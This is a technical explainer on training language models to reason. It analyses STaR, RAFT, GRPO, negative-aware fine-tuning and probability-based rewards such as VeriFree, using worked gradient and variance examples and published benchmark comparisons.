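Without weights or limits, fine-tuning on question A's samples initially follows the policy gradient, but it stops at (0, 0.6, 0.4). This is the sampling model's posterior, its distribution over rationales that end in the right answer.

Statisticians know this procedure as expectation-maximization, or EM, a standard way to train models with hidden variables. It alternates between two steps.

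1. **Expectation.** Work out how probable each value of the hidden variable is, given the observed data and the current parameters. In filtered fine-tuning, the program does this by sampling rationales and keeping those that end in the right answer, since these are draws from the posterior.
2. **Maximization.** Choose new parameters that make the data and those hidden values as probable as possible together. Fine-tuning on the surviving samples does this.

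Phan and colleagues describe STaR in these terms, as a biased, sampling-based form of EM. In EM, taking many steps on one set is simply what the maximization step requires. EM also comes with its own version of the lower bound, which is tighter for a single question:

log J ≥ log p + the average of log(m(r) / s(r)) over correct samples

By the end of training on question A, r2 and r3 have both doubled in probability. The right-hand side is then log 0.5 + log 2 = 0, which correctly gives an expected reward of 1. The earlier bound gave only 0.85.

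Fine-tuning can also be seen as a projection, which finds the distribution closest to a target among those the model can represent. Here the target is the posterior, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the model, which is the average of log(posterior probability / model probability) over draws from the posterior. At the start of training it equals −log p, where p is the pass rate, because every correct rationale is 1/p times as likely under the posterior as under the model. The distance is 0.69 for question A and 4.6 for a question with a pass rate of 0.01, so the model starts much further from the posterior on hard questions.

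Long training also makes the weighting of questions less important. Averaging the loss over the pooled training set gives a different gradient from averaging within each question first, but the target for each question is the same. If the model can match all the targets at once, long training leads to the same result under either weighting. The weighting matters when training stops early or when fitting one question worsens the fit on another. No weighting can help a question with no correct sample.

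### Restarting from the original model

STaR's restart fits EM much better than it fits the policy gradient. In EM, the samples define the target, and training can start from any parameters as long as it ends close to that target. A policy-gradient step has to start from the model that generated the samples.

Suppose that after several rounds the model writing the rationales has probabilities of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) on question A, while the original model has (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The filtered set is 11% r2 and 89% r3. The first fine-tuning step from the original model follows (−0.50, −0.19, 0.69), which pushes r2 down. The policy gradient would push r2 up, by 0.15 at the original model and by 0.01 at the model writing the rationales. So even the first step may be a poor estimate of a policy gradient from the second round on.

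The drawback of restarting is that the model must relearn everything from each training set. If the model writing the rationales misses a question it used to solve, that question drops out of the next set. But restarting also keeps the parameters from drifting further from the pretrained model with every round. Zelikman and colleagues say they restart to avoid overfitting, but their paper does not compare restarting with continued training.

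ReST-EM, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind named after expectation-maximization (EM), made the EM interpretation explicit. Like STaR, it fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round, but it samples many rationales per problem, which approximate the posterior better than a single greedy one. Qin and Springenberg interpret the ReST family of methods as repeatedly maximizing the lower bound on expected reward, without importance weights. The restarts in the pipelines for DeepSeek-R1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 can be interpreted the same way.

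### Imitating success as a trust-region problem

EM identifies the policy that training approaches, but not whether that policy is good. Russo answers this question for the ideal case in which the model imitates its successes exactly. The result is part of the theory of trust-region methods, which estimate how much a change of policy would improve the reward. They then maximize that estimate within a limited distance of the old policy, because the estimate is reliable only near it. PPO is a related, simpler method.

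Russo proved that exact imitation of successes solves a problem of this kind. The measure of distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for a single choice among actions is

χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

The old policy and its success rates determine the size of the region, so no one has to choose it. The size equals what Russo calls action-influence, which is the variance of the success rate across the old policy's actions divided by the square of the average success rate. When there is a single choice to make, the action-influence equals both the χ² distance moved and the relative improvement in expected reward at the solution. With a sequence of choices, the equality holds at each state, but with the estimated improvement in place of the actual one.

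When the choice of action barely affects the chance of success, the theorem implies that imitation will barely improve the policy. Russo's example is a choice between two slot machine arms that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. The arms account for 49.5% and 50.5% of its successes, so imitating those successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the best possible rate of 0.505.

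| | Two arms | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Success rate after exact imitation | 0.50005 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative improvement, χ² distance and action-influence | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.25 |

#### Why an answer check is different

In the slot-machine example, the worse arm often pays out, so the filter keeps lucky choices along with good ones. A program that checks answers, however, always gives the same result for the same text. Each complete text in question A therefore passes every time or never, and a model that imitates only passing texts always passes. The same holds for every training question with an initial pass rate above zero, however low.

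The outcome of choosing a single token can still look random. Suppose solutions that begin with "First" succeed 50.5% of the time and those that begin with "Let" succeed 49.5% of the time. Exactly imitating the correct solutions barely changes the choice of first word. But it also changes every later choice, including the ones where solutions go wrong, and together these changes remove all the failures. The environment adds no randomness, since choosing a token always appends that token.

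Qin and Springenberg use a similar two-armed example to show that fine-tuning on successes can miss the best policy. One arm always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time. Starting from an even split, fine-tuning on successes leads to a policy that pulls the better arm two-thirds of the time and succeeds with probability 5/6, while importance weighting leads to one that always pulls the better arm. This argument for importance weights is much weaker when a fixed answer check scores the complete text, unless the check makes random errors.

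Russo describes imitation of success as conservative because the χ² distance heavily penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare action. If the old policy is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), the distance is about 1 when the new policy moves all the probability to the first action, and 49 when it moves it all to the third. The distance used by TRPO, the method that PPO simplifies, penalizes the new policy for dropping actions that the old one took, so it is infinite in both cases.

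The label describes the slot machine better than it describes reasoning with checked answers. If the whole text counts as one action, the action-influence is (1 − p) / p, where p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 0.01 gives an action-influence of 99, so the trust region allows a rationale's probability to rise from 0.01 to 1 in a single round.

#### From the ideal case to a trained model

Real models imitate imperfectly. For text generation, Russo proved that a model's success rate differs from that of a perfect imitation by at most √(Δ / 2), where Δ is how much lower the model's average log-probability on successful texts is. If Δ is 0.02, the two success rates are within 0.1 of each other. But Δ is an average over all the successful texts that the sampling model might write, so a model can fit its training texts closely while Δ stays large.

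Phan and colleagues criticize STaR for estimating its gradient from stale rationales. In Russo's account, the rationales are not stale, because they define the target that the model is trained to reach. There is also a practical reason to train on each set for many steps, since generating and checking rationales often takes far more resources than extra training. Both views can be right, because the criticism is about the direction of each step, while Russo's account is about the target. But Russo's defense of reuse requires samples that represent the target well.

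### Repeated rounds

Russo's theorem covers one round and leaves open how fast repeated rounds converge. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proved that repeated rounds lead to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy had some probability of taking. Štrupl and colleagues had earlier shown that an equivalent procedure converges in the limit, but not how many rounds it needs.

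For a single choice among actions, each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and rescales the results to add up to 1. After k rounds, an action's probability is proportional to its initial probability times its success rate to the power k. For Russo's two arms, the ratio of the better arm's probability to the other's is (0.505 / 0.495)ᵏ, so it takes 230 rounds before the policy pulls the better arm 99% of the time.

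In general, for a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best reward grows no faster than log(1/ε), so making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed number of rounds to this bound. That number becomes very large when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. A separate bound is proportional to 1/ε and otherwise depends only on how probable the best actions were at the start. For sequences of choices in which later rewards count for less, the bound is a power of 1/ε, with an exponent that depends on the problem.

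With a fixed answer check on complete texts, wrong rationales have a success rate of zero and vanish after one exact round, so a second round on question A would change nothing. STaR needs many rounds because its rounds are far from exact. It uses one rationale per question, and new questions enter the training set only after the model has improved on others. Brun and Sun assume exact updates that are separate for each state, so their rates do not predict how fast this happens.

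The restriction to actions that the first policy supports also applies here in practice. Although softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, a program that makes one attempt per question will almost never find a correct rationale if all the correct ones together have a probability of one in a million.

### Memorized rationales

A training set with one greedy rationale per question represents the posterior poorly. If the set contains only r2 for question A, fine-tuning ends at (0, 1, 0). The pass rate is 1, as it is at the true posterior, but the model has moved a χ² distance of 2.33 instead of 1. The extra movement doesn't increase the reward, and it reduces the probability of r3 to zero.

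Phan and colleagues found strong signs that this happens in practice. They ran STaR on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and recorded the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of a whole rationale, at the last training step. It was below 0.06 on all 27 tasks and below 0.01 on 19. A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the entire text, and a loss of 0.01 to 99%.

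Ordinary text is much less predictable, because small uncertainties about each token compound over a long text. The loss also could not have fallen so low if the training set had reflected a varied posterior. For a 60–40 mixture of two rationales, as in question A, the lowest possible loss is 0.67. The model had evidently learned to reproduce one text per question.

Memorization also stalls the loop. A model that gives a rationale a probability of 99% will write it again under greedy decoding, so the next training set is almost the same as the last. The restart resets the parameters but does not break this cycle, because the training data still contains the memorized rationales. Phan and colleagues note that if every question had a correct rationale, memorizing them would be a perfect solution on the training set. In their runs, however, some questions never got a correct rationale.

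The small training sets made memorization likely. Most of the tasks had only 150 training questions, compared with 9,741 in CommonsenseQA. The rationales were memorized even though Phan and colleagues used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains only a short series of input vectors placed in front of the question. STaR's average test score was 62.0%, compared with 70.4% for prompt tuning on answers without any reasoning. In the original CommonsenseQA experiment, STaR had scored higher than training on answers alone. Phan and colleagues suggest that the small training sets explain the reversal.

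Zelikman and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem. When they trained a model on addition without the second pass that uses hints, and began with 300 training steps instead of 40, it overfitted to one-digit sums, almost the only ones it could solve at that stage. They also found that training more slowly in the early rounds gave better final models. An early training set reflects what a weak model happens to get right, so there is less reason to fit it closely.

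No experiment here isolates the harm from the repeated steps. The closest comparison is between STaR and Phan and colleagues' method, which took four random samples per question and drew new rationales at every step. It beat STaR by a large margin on GSM8K but by only 2.6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, where the signs of memorization were clearest. Fresh samples alone may not explain even the large gain, since the method, unlike STaR, also sampled at random. The small gain on BIG-Bench Hard suggests that with so few questions, a model can overfit to the questions themselves even when the rationales keep changing.

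## What is lost when wrong answers are thrown away

When every fresh sample for a question fails the answer check, the filter leaves nothing from that question to train on. The filter also discards failed attempts at questions the model sometimes gets right. Reinforcement learning with a baseline uses those failures to make wrong texts less probable. How much filtered fine-tuning loses by ignoring them depends on the pass rate and on whether training reuses samples.

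### How right and wrong attempts share the gradient

For one question, let S be the average score function of the right attempts and F that of the wrong attempts. The score function averages zero over all attempts, and a fraction p of them are right, so

p × S + (1 − p) × F = 0

With an indicator reward and no baseline, only right attempts count, so the gradient of the pass rate is ∇p = p × S. By the equation above, ∇p also equals −(1 − p) × F. On average, then, making right attempts more probable changes the model in the same direction as making wrong attempts less probable.

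A baseline b gives each right attempt a weight of 1 − b and each wrong attempt a weight of −b. The average update is

p × (1 − b) × S − (1 − p) × b × F = (1 − b) × ∇p + b × ∇p = ∇p

With a baseline of b, right attempts contribute a share 1 − b of the expected gradient, and wrong attempts contribute the remaining b. Filtered fine-tuning has a baseline of zero, so right attempts contribute all of it. If the samples come from the current model, dropping the failures leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

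For question A, with a baseline of 0.5, the right attempts, r2 and r3, together contribute (−0.125, 0.075, 0.05) to the gradient on average, and the wrong attempt, r1, contributes the same amount. For question B, with a baseline equal to the pass rate of 0.8, the wrong attempt, r3, contributes (0.08, 0.048, −0.128) on average. This is 80% of the gradient, although the model writes r3 only one time in five.

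A program that discards wrong answers must also set the baseline to zero. If it instead keeps a baseline of p, the question's pass rate, the average update shrinks from ∇p to (1 − p) × ∇p. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 then keeps only a tenth of its influence, and training follows a different objective.

### The cost in variance

Since the expected gradient stays the same, the cost of dropping failures is extra noise. To estimate it, suppose that every attempt's score function has the same squared length, L, and that the true gradient is very short by comparison, as it is in real models. The variance of a one-sample estimate is then about

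[p × (1 − b)² + (1 − p) × b²] × L

The table gives the number in square brackets for three ways of using the samples.

| Pass rate | Right attempts only (b = 0) | Wrong attempts only (b = 1) | Both (b = p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Training only on correct answers multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by 1 / (1 − p) compared with using both correct and wrong answers, where p is the pass rate. Filtered fine-tuning therefore loses very little on hard questions, since the variance rises by only about 1% at a pass rate of 0.01. The loss grows as questions get easier, with the variance doubling at a pass rate of 0.5 and increasing tenfold at 0.9.

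The rarer outcome is more informative. At a pass rate of 0.9, F is nine times as long as S, so a typical failure gives a much clearer direction than a typical success. At 0.01 the reverse holds, and a wrong attempt gives almost no indication of how to find the right answer. These figures are approximate because failed attempts by language models are often longer than successful ones, as Decugis and colleagues note.

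### Failures in reused samples

All of this assumes that the samples come from the current model. After the first training step on a batch, the score function no longer averages to zero over the old samples, so the baseline affects the direction of the update as well as its noise.

In Question A, fine-tuning on a fixed set of right samples ends at probabilities of (0, 0.6, 0.4). If the program also keeps the wrong samples, with a baseline of 0.5, and reuses the whole set without correction, every step changes the logits by (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), whatever the model's current probabilities are. Training keeps lowering r1's logit long after the model has stopped writing r1, and r2's lead over r3 keeps growing. After 100 such steps, r2 has more than 99% of the probability.

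*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline on old samples pulls the model back towards the one that generated them. Guaranteeing stable training generally requires a baseline as low as the lowest reward, at which point failures have no effect. With an indicator reward, this is filtered fine-tuning. STaR trains for thousands of steps on one set of samples, so throwing away the wrong answers helps keep its training stable, even though the model then learns nothing from them.

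AsymRE, a method from Meta, gives failures less weight without discarding them by setting the baseline somewhat below the average reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding a term for imitating the older model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) offers the intuition that old failures should count for less because they are another model's mistakes, which the current model may no longer make. PPO and GRPO keep the failures and limit the probability ratio instead.

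### Questions without a right answer

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With 16 attempts, this is 85% at a pass rate of 0.01. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives 18.5% at a pass rate of 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.2 for the same number of attempts. GRPO also learns nothing when every attempt is right, so it wastes a group of k attempts with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026).

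These empty groups do not bias REINFORCE. A question with a pass rate of 0.01 contributes nothing to most batches and a relatively large update to a few, and the average update is correct. But those few updates are noisy because each usually depends on a single correct answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives this effect for GRPO.

More attempts per question shorten the wait for a right answer and make the gradient estimate less noisy. At a pass rate of 0.01, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and at 0.001 it takes about 3,000. To limit the extra computation, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard questions more attempts than easy ones, as GVM-RAFT does, and reports training up to twice as fast with the same total number of attempts.

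If the model's pass rate on a question is zero or nearly zero, no realistic number of attempts will help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such questions the dead zone. On its set of hard problems, GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. The rest can become solvable if training on other questions improves the model, or if the program supplies a hint or other help. Another option is to fine-tune on a correct solution from a stronger model, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*.

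It is harder to tell how much unsolved questions hold training back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model leaves more questions unsolved, so the correlation does not show that those questions cause the poor performance.

### RAFT against GRPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each round used 1,024 questions with four attempts per question, and training took more than one step per round. RAFT trained only on the right attempts, and RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and limits. Reinforce trained on every attempt, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reinforce-Rej did the same but skipped questions whose four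 attempts were all right or all wrong. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ used no wrong answers but scored within a point of GRPO on both models. On the Qwen model, handling reused samples better raised the score by 3.8 points, while RAFT++ and GRPO differed by only 0.2 points. Limits on the probability ratio were needed for this gain, since a version with the ratio but no limits did worse than plain RAFT.

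Xiong and colleagues then changed Reinforce one component at a time on the Llama model. Removing questions with only wrong attempts helped most. Removing questions with only right attempts helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it drops questions the model gets wrong on every attempt.

The variance formula suggests why these questions could be harmful. Using rewards of 1 and −1 is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from a reward of 1 or 0, then doubling the result. At a pass rate of 0.01, that baseline gives about 25 times the variance of a baseline of zero, for the same expected gradient. Nearly all of the extra variance comes from lowering the probability of wrong attempts, which filtered fine-tuning avoids by giving them no weight.

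Ignoring questions the model fails completely cannot be the whole reason for GRPO's advantage. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives zero weight to every attempt at such questions, but when Xiong and colleagues made only this change to Reinforce, the reward did not improve.

### Training on wrong answers alone

If right and wrong attempts give the same expected gradient, a model should also be able to learn from wrong attempts alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 competition-style training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem. One version only raised the probability of right attempts, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The table gives results on the MATH test set.

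| Training, score in % | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, right attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone was almost as good as GRPO at pass@1 and better at pass@256. Training on successes alone improved pass@1 but made the model worse than the original at pass@4 and above. The contrast was sharper on Qwen3-4B, where training on failures alone brought pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on successes alone did not improve the model.

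The two versions have the same objective, since raising the probability of a right answer is the same as lowering the probability of a wrong one. The gap between them must come from noise, the several steps taken on each batch, or how the optimizer turns gradients into steps. Noise fits this dataset well as an explanation, because the model already solved 63% of the test problems before training, and at high pass rates failures give a less noisy gradient estimate than successes. The version in the last row is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.91, so failures supply 91% of its expected gradient.

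*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that training on failures alone did not work as well. Its method for training on both successes and failures was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone only matched DAPO at pass@32. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of attempt alone damaged the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes alone taught the model to guess answers without reasoning, and training on failures alone eventually produced garbled text.

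Lowering the probability of a wrong text risks producing garbled text, because it does not specify what should replace the wrong one. It also penalizes every token, including those in sound steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 R1 rationales with wrong answers still improved it substantially, which suggests that failed attempts contain much useful material. Scores were 5–10% lower than with rationales that ended in right answers.

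### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to use failures in supervised fine-tuning without the runaway updates seen in question A. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that the sampling model's probabilities, s(r), are a mixture of two distributions:

s(r) = p × right(r) + (1 − p) × wrong(r)

Here right(r) is the posterior and wrong(r) is the distribution of rationales that end in a wrong answer. The method has three steps.

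1. Let the model being trained, m(r), take the place of right(r), since the posterior is what it should learn.
2. Solve the equation for the other distribution: wrong(r) = [s(r) − p × m(r)] / (1 − p).
3. For right samples, raise the logarithm of m(r). For wrong samples, raise the logarithm of wrong(r), which lowers m(r).

Suppose training on question A has brought the probability of r1 down from 0.5 to 0.2. The formula then gives wrong(r1) = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.8. As the model's probability of r1 approaches zero, wrong(r1) approaches its maximum of 1 and the push on r1 fades. Training ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4), as it does with filtered fine-tuning. On the first step after sampling, the gradient is identical to GRPO's if both methods weight the questions the same way.

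Chen and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing new samples throughout. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Fine-tuning only on correct answers produced about 80% of the improvement on each model. Training on wrong answers as well added the remaining 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, but penalizing wrong answers too heavily made the results worse.

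These gaps look larger than the one Xiong and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, plain RAFT was also 4.0 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap by handling reused samples better. Chen and colleagues did not test RAFT++, so some of the benefit they attribute to failures might be achieved without using them.

### Loss of entropy

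In several of these experiments, training on successes alone made the model's output less varied. Researchers usually track this with entropy, the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model samples. Low entropy means the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, entropy dropped quickly when the model was trained only on right attempts, stayed near its original level when it was trained only on wrong ones, and fell more gradually with GRPO. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast between right and wrong attempts for open-ended questions. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds. Its entropy then settled at a low level, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the entropy of RAFT++ higher on the Llama model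 and improved its later results. At least part of the problem can therefore be fixed without using wrong attempts.

The expected gradient cannot explain the drop, because it is the same with and without failures. Noise can explain some of it. Suppose a model has two equally probable rationales for a question, and both are right. One unit step on a single sample, with no baseline, raises the probability of the sampled rationale to 0.73 and lowers the other to 0.27. The average change to the logits is zero, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 whichever rationale is sampled. A baseline equal to the pass rate, here 1, would prevent this update, as would training only on failures, since there are none.

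Decugis and colleagues point to the optimizer as another cause. Raising the probability of a sampled token slightly lowers the logits of all the others, and lowering it does the opposite. If the weights of right and wrong attempts add up to zero, these effects cancel. Otherwise a tiny push remains on tokens that the model never samples. This push would be negligible with ordinary gradient steps, but Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the step for each parameter, so even a tiny push can produce a full-sized update. Training on successes alone therefore makes all the unsampled tokens less probable, and entropy collapses. They all become more probable if failures get too much weight, and the model can then lose useful skills from its earlier fine-tuning.

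High entropy is not a goal in itself. Across the weightings that Decugis and colleagues tested, higher entropy went with less varied output. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also found that several methods raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning.

### When failures are worth using

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for keeping wrong answers, calling negative feedback indispensable in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* They trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight attempts per problem, and tested them on five English mathematics benchmarks. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RAFT reduced average accuracy from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version,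 both methods raised accuracy from 32.8%, RAFT to 36.0% and GRPO to 37.3%.

The smaller model may have collapsed for another reason. This version of RAFT kept the highest-scoring attempt at every question, and a correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 points even if it was wrong. When all eight attempts failed, the model could therefore train on a wrong answer, which a strict filter would have removed. Carrino and colleagues also tested GRPO without its negative weights, and it too did worse than full GRPO. That version kept GRPO's baseline, which reduced the influence of easy questions.

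Evidence is mixed on how model size affects the value of training on failures. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more for larger models, because their 32-billion-parameter model gained more from them. But their smaller model had extra mathematical pretraining, so the two differed in more than size. Decugis and colleagues gave failures two to three times the weight of successes for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.25 times for a 32-billion-parameter one. They argue that a smaller model's right answers tend to follow a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them narrows the output sooner. They recommend starting most runs with equal total weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses.

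Differences in pass rates may explain why some of these findings seem to conflict. Dropping failures does little harm while most questions are hard, which fits RAFT++'s fast start. As the model improves, more questions become easy for it and the harm grows, which fits RAFT++'s later slowdown. No experiment here separates this effect from the loss of entropy, which happens over the same period.

The choice also depends on whether the answer check is more reliable when it accepts an answer or when it rejects one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that can be trusted only when they reject an answer. On both models tested, training on the rejected attempts alone gave the best average pass@16 of the reinforcement-learning methods compared. With one model, it did worse than GRPO on only one benchmark, where the check rejected the smallest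 share of wrong answers.

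## Scoring a rationale by the probability of the right answer

Even a perfectly reliable answer check discards information, because it records only whether one sampled answer was right, not how probable the rationale made the right answer. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time after one rationale and 10% of the time after another. If it samples one answer after each, both rationales get the same reward 34% of the time, and 3% of the time only the worse one gets a reward.

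The probability of the reference answer given the rationale, p(y | x, r), is the product of the model's next-token probabilities for the answer. To compute it, the program places the reference answer after the rationale and runs the model once over the combined text, without sampling or checking an answer.

### The same average with less noise

The indicator reward is 1 if the sampled answer is right and 0 otherwise, so its average for a given rationale is p(y | x, r), the probability of the right answer. Using this probability as the reward leaves the expected reward unchanged but removes the noise from sampling the answer. For a rationale that yields the right answer 70% of the time, the indicator reward has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the probability reward is always 0.7 and so has zero variance.

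The noise from sampling the rationale remains. In the earlier example with a careful rationale (probability 0.6, right 90% of the time) and a careless one (probability 0.4, right 20% of the time), the indicator reward has a variance of 0.236. Half of it comes from sampling the answer, so the probability reward has a variance of 0.118.

The benefit is smaller when the rationale nearly determines the answer. After "so the total is 7", the model will almost certainly answer 7, so p(y | x, r) is close to 1 if 7 is correct and close to 0 otherwise. For questions A and B, where each rationale always leads to the same answer, the two rewards are identical.

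### A gradient in two parts

The earlier derivation of the policy gradient assumed that the reward for a text does not depend on the model's parameters. The probability reward does depend on them, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σᵣ ∇p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) + Σᵣ p(r | x) × ∇p(y | x, r)

Applying the rule for the gradient of a logarithm to both terms gives

∇J = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) × [∇log p(r | x) + ∇log p(y | x, r)]

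The first term in the brackets is a policy gradient on the rationale, with p(y | x, r) as the reward. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by the same probability.

Filtered fine-tuning has the same two parts, because its target text includes both the rationale and the answer. If a rationale yields the right answer 70% of the time, the filter keeps it in 70% of attempts with a weight of 1, while the probability reward keeps it every time with a weight of 0.7.

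A baseline belongs only in the first part. Subtracting one there does not change the expected gradient, because the score function of a sampled rationale averages to zero. The supervised part always raises the probability of the same reference answer, so its gradient does not average to zero, and a baseline would change the objective.

The 2025 method VeriFree uses this two-part gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that, without a baseline, VeriFree's one-sample estimate never has higher variance than the estimate that uses the indicator. Leaving out the baseline lowered the final accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by more than three points.

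The method also has to insert the reference answer at the right place, because the same characters can form different tokens depending on what follows them. Inserting it elsewhere can create a token sequence that the model would not have written. VeriFree ends the rationale just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer, where the token boundary is always the same. Training was unstable when Zhou and colleagues split the text at the end of the tag instead.

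"Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers" compares VeriFree with reinforcement learning that uses a second language model to check answers. Both methods were used to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checking model. On the two smaller models, the methods differed by half a point or less. The checking model's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the probability reward.

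A second experiment compared VeriFree with a rule-based check on 12,000 math problems. Across six math benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.0% with VeriFree and 58.4% with the check, up from 45.0% before training. Most of the 0.6-point difference between the two came from AIME 2024, the smallest benchmark. The two rewards gave about the same result, as expected from their shared objective.

### Several ways to write the same answer

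The probability reward matches the indicator exactly only if a single string counts as right. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and a math check also accepts 1.6. If the model writes 8/5 with probability 0.4 and 1.6 with probability 0.6 after a sound rationale, the check always gives a reward of 1, but the probability reward is 0.4. Training on the probability reward therefore teaches the model to write answers the way the dataset does, as well as to reason better.

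Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. When they added equivalent correct answers to a math dataset, the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved slightly. VeriFree scored about the same on MMLU-Pro when its training data included longer answers (63.2%) as when it had only short ones (63.5%).

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) takes another approach to answers with many acceptable wordings. The model still generates an answer, and the reward is the expected probability of the reference answer given the generated one. An answer consistent with the reference can therefore receive partial credit without matching it word for word.

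### The logarithm as a reward

Other methods use log p(y | x, r) as the reward. This gives a lower bound on log p(y | x), the marginal log-likelihood. The proof uses the earlier inequality u ≥ 1 + log u:

1. Set u = p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).
2. Average both sides over the model's rationales. Since p(y | x) is the average of p(y | x, r), the left side becomes 1.
3. The right side becomes 1 + the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x). Rearranging gives

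log p(y | x) ≥ Σᵣ p(r | x) × log p(y | x, r)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Suppose two rationales are equally likely, and the right answer has probability 0.9 given the first and 0.1 given the second. The marginal probability of the right answer is then 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms, −0.11 and −2.30, is −1.20.

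*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two sides are equal if every rationale gives the right answer the same probability. Otherwise the gap is the KL divergence from the model's distribution over rationales to the posterior, which is 0.51 in this example. The gap can even be infinite. For question A, the pass rate is 0.5, but the bound is minus infinity because r1 never leads to the right answer.

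Their method, JEPO, tightens the bound by sampling several rationales and taking the logarithm of their average answer probability. In the example, the bound rises from −1.20 with one rationale to −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four.

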